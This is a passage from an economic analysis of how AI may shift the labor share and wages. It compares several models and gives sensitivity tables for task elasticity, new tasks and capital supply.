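The elasticity between people and AI determines whether people keep their income. If they lose it, who gains depends on how fast hardware grows. Physical capital receives all the income only if AI keeps growing faster than the hardware it runs on. That is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's baseline assumptions, that physical capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run. Equal growth would leave physical capital's share constant. To know whether to tax chips or software, a forecaster would therefore need a forecast of hardware supply as well as an elasticity.

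### When all the change is between workers

In Jackson and Kanik's competitive economy, the labor share is always 100 percent because labor is the only original input. Workers make AI, and firms use AI and other workers to make consumer goods, so every dollar spent on AI ends up as somebody's pay.

Pay still diverges sharply. AI can replace some workers perfectly, so while firms employ both, these workers earn exactly what AI costs. Competition also holds the price of AI down to the wages of the people who build it. Combining the two conditions gives

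wage of AI builders / wage of replaceable workers = (constant × AI productivity)^(1/*b*)

where *b* is the builders' part of the cost of making AI. If *b* is one half, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the wage ratio. The number of workers in each group doesn't affect the ratio. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers in the paper's examples, uses AI without competing with it, and their pay rises in line with GDP.

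A forecaster who held the labor share fixed in this economy would predict total pay correctly but be wrong about the pay of every group except the third. Jackson and Kanik report that their main results extend well beyond Cobb-Douglas production. Assuming that one company monopolizes AI changes more. The monopolist raises the price of AI, which slows the fall in replaceable workers' pay but turns part of national income into profit.

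AI can also make wages more equal. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models AI that can automate tasks, augment them, or simplify them so that less skilled people can do them. In the paper's moderate scenario, the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent and average wages rise by 28 percent. Simplification causes most of the fall in inequality, while automation and augmentation account for most of the rise in average wages.

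In Althoff and Reichardt's model, each occupation has its own labor share, which depends on the elasticity between its tasks, the weight of the automated tasks and the cost of the machines that do them. When they add a cost of using AI that is higher for less skilled workers, in line with current patterns of use, the wage ratio falls by only 15 percent and the rise in average wages shrinks to 0.3 percent. A forecaster using this model to predict average wages would need good evidence on who adopts AI.

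### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios with other elasticities

Korinek and colleagues test two of their inputs, the supply of capital and the rigidity of pay in cognitive occupations. Pay rigidity has large effects on workers in the extreme scenario. If pay adjusts immediately, cognitive wages fall by 42 percent and overall unemployment is 3.1 percent. If it adjusts very slowly, cognitive wages end up 3 percent higher than without AI, but unemployment reaches 15.2 percent. The labor share stays between about 45 and 46 percent throughout, judging by the published figures for wages, unemployment and GDP.

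The tests leave the task elasticity at 0.5. The model's exact formula for the labor share makes it possible to try other values:

labor share = 1 − [0.4 + 0.6 × UT × (e^(−(1 − σ_T)G) − N)] × e^((1 − σ_T) × change in rental price)

As before, T is the part of all work done with AI, U the automated part of it, N the number of new tasks per automated task, and G the productivity gain. G and the change in the rental price are in logarithms. If the return to capital stays fixed, the last factor equals 1. For the substantial scenario at the original elasticity of 0.5, the steps are:

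1. Automated part of all work: UT = 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.09
2. Relative spending on automated tasks after the cost saving: e^(−0.5 × 0.45) = 0.799
3. Less new tasks: 0.799 − 0.25 = 0.549
4. Added capital share: 0.6 × 0.09 × 0.549 = 0.030
5. Labor share: 1 − (0.4 + 0.030) = 57.0 percent

This matches the published figure for an unlimited supply of capital. The next table gives new calculations for other elasticities, which Korinek and colleagues do not report. All other inputs stay the same, including how much firms use AI.

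| σ_T, with the return to capital fixed | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59.6% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 57.0% | 49.1% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| 1.5 | 59.2% | 54.6% | 35.8% |

Varying the elasticity changes the labor share by less than half a percentage point in the modest scenario and by 15 points in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, a forecast that got output right but held the labor share fixed would overstate labor income by 17 percent at the lowest elasticity and 67 percent at the highest.

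Pay can rise here even when the labor share falls. In the extreme scenario, if all displaced workers have found jobs, the average wage is higher than it would be without AI, by 26 percent at an elasticity of 0.25 and by 56 percent at 1.5. A higher elasticity lets firms substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones more easily. This raises productivity, which also raises wages because the return to capital is fixed.

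### Cost savings, new tasks and scarce capital

The elasticity matters more when automation saves more. Suppose AI automates 27 percent of human work, as in the extreme scenario, while no new tasks appear and the return to capital is fixed.

| Productivity gain on automated tasks | Labor share, σ_T = 0.5 | Labor share, σ_T = 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 44.6% | 43.0% | 1.6 points |
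| 35% | 46.1% | 41.2% | 4.9 points |
| 123% | 49.1% | 35.8% | 13.3 points |
| 395% | 52.7% | 23.9% | 28.8 points |

The last row uses a plausible gain, which earlier research estimated from conversations with Claude. Korinek and colleagues assume much smaller gains, based on field trials and reports from leading firms. After automation has reduced labor's share, better AI partly restores it if the elasticity is 0.5 but reduces it further if the elasticity is 1.5.

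New tasks for people can matter as much as the elasticity. The next table shows the extreme scenario with different values for both, again with a fixed return to capital.

| σ_T | No new tasks | One for every two automated | One for every one automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51.1% | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 49.1% | 57.2% | 65.3% |
| 1 | 43.8% | 51.9% | 60.0% |
| 1.5 | 35.8% | 43.9% | 52.0% |

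Moving from no new tasks to one new human task for every automated task adds 16 points to the labor share at every elasticity. Varying the elasticity across its whole range changes the share by slightly less. In the substantial scenario, where automation saves less, the same change in new tasks moves the share by 5.4 points, while varying the elasticity moves it by only 2.9. When the elasticity is above 1, the labor share can fall even if a new human task replaces every automated one, because spending moves toward the cheaper machine tasks. At an elasticity of 1.5, it falls to 52 percent.

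These results assume that investors supply unlimited capital at today's return. The next calculation instead uses the published capital-supply elasticity of 3 and solves for the rental price at which demand for capital equals supply. It again assumes that displaced workers have found jobs, so the labor share in the extreme scenario at an elasticity of 0.5 is slightly below the published 45.2 percent.

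| σ_T, with capital-supply elasticity of 3 | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.1% | 44.5% |
| 0.5 | 56.1% | 44.6% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| 1.5 | 55.7% | 42.2% |

At a capital-supply elasticity of 3, the task elasticity loses most of its effect on the labor share. A low task elasticity helps workers by reducing spending on cheap automated tasks, but it also means that firms keep buying capital when its rental price rises, and these two effects nearly cancel. If capital is scarcer, a low task elasticity lowers the labor share. With a capital-supply elasticity of 1, the published labor share in the extreme scenario is 41.2 percent at a task elasticity of 0.5, but it would be 43.8 percent at a task elasticity of 1.

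The 2030 scenarios are therefore less sensitive to σ_T than they appear in calculations with a fixed return. Over so few years, the extent of automation and the creation of new tasks deserve more attention than the task elasticity. The elasticity becomes important over longer periods, once investors have built more capital and AI has produced larger savings.

### Which assumption drives each of the other projections

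In Acemoglu's forecast, the elasticity barely matters because AI affects so little of the economy. Doubling the affected fraction would double the productivity gain, while raising σ_T from 0.5 to 2 would increase it by only about an eighth. Arnon's larger estimate also depends mostly on how many tasks AI reaches and how quickly firms adopt it.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast labor shares directly, so there is no elasticity to vary. The closest substitute for a sensitivity test is to compare respondents' forecasts. Under rapid progress, the median AI expert forecasts a labor share five percentage points below the median economist's.

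Yango's result depends directly on the elasticity between labor and AI. With the other inputs unchanged, a 10 percent increase in AI capital lowers the labor share by 1.4 percent at an elasticity of 3 and by 1.0 percent at Yango's value of 2. At an elasticity of 1, the increase has no effect, and at 0.5 it raises the share by 2.1 percent. Yango's robustness check instead varies the elasticity between physical capital and the combination of labor and AI, which affects wages more than this result.

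In Jones and Tonetti's model, the long-run labor share depends on whether machines can ever do the hardest tasks. If the elasticity σ_T is below 1, its exact value affects how quickly output grows, but not whether workers eventually receive all income or none. If it were above 1, tasks that only people can do would no longer limit output, and labor's share could fall to zero even if people kept those tasks forever.
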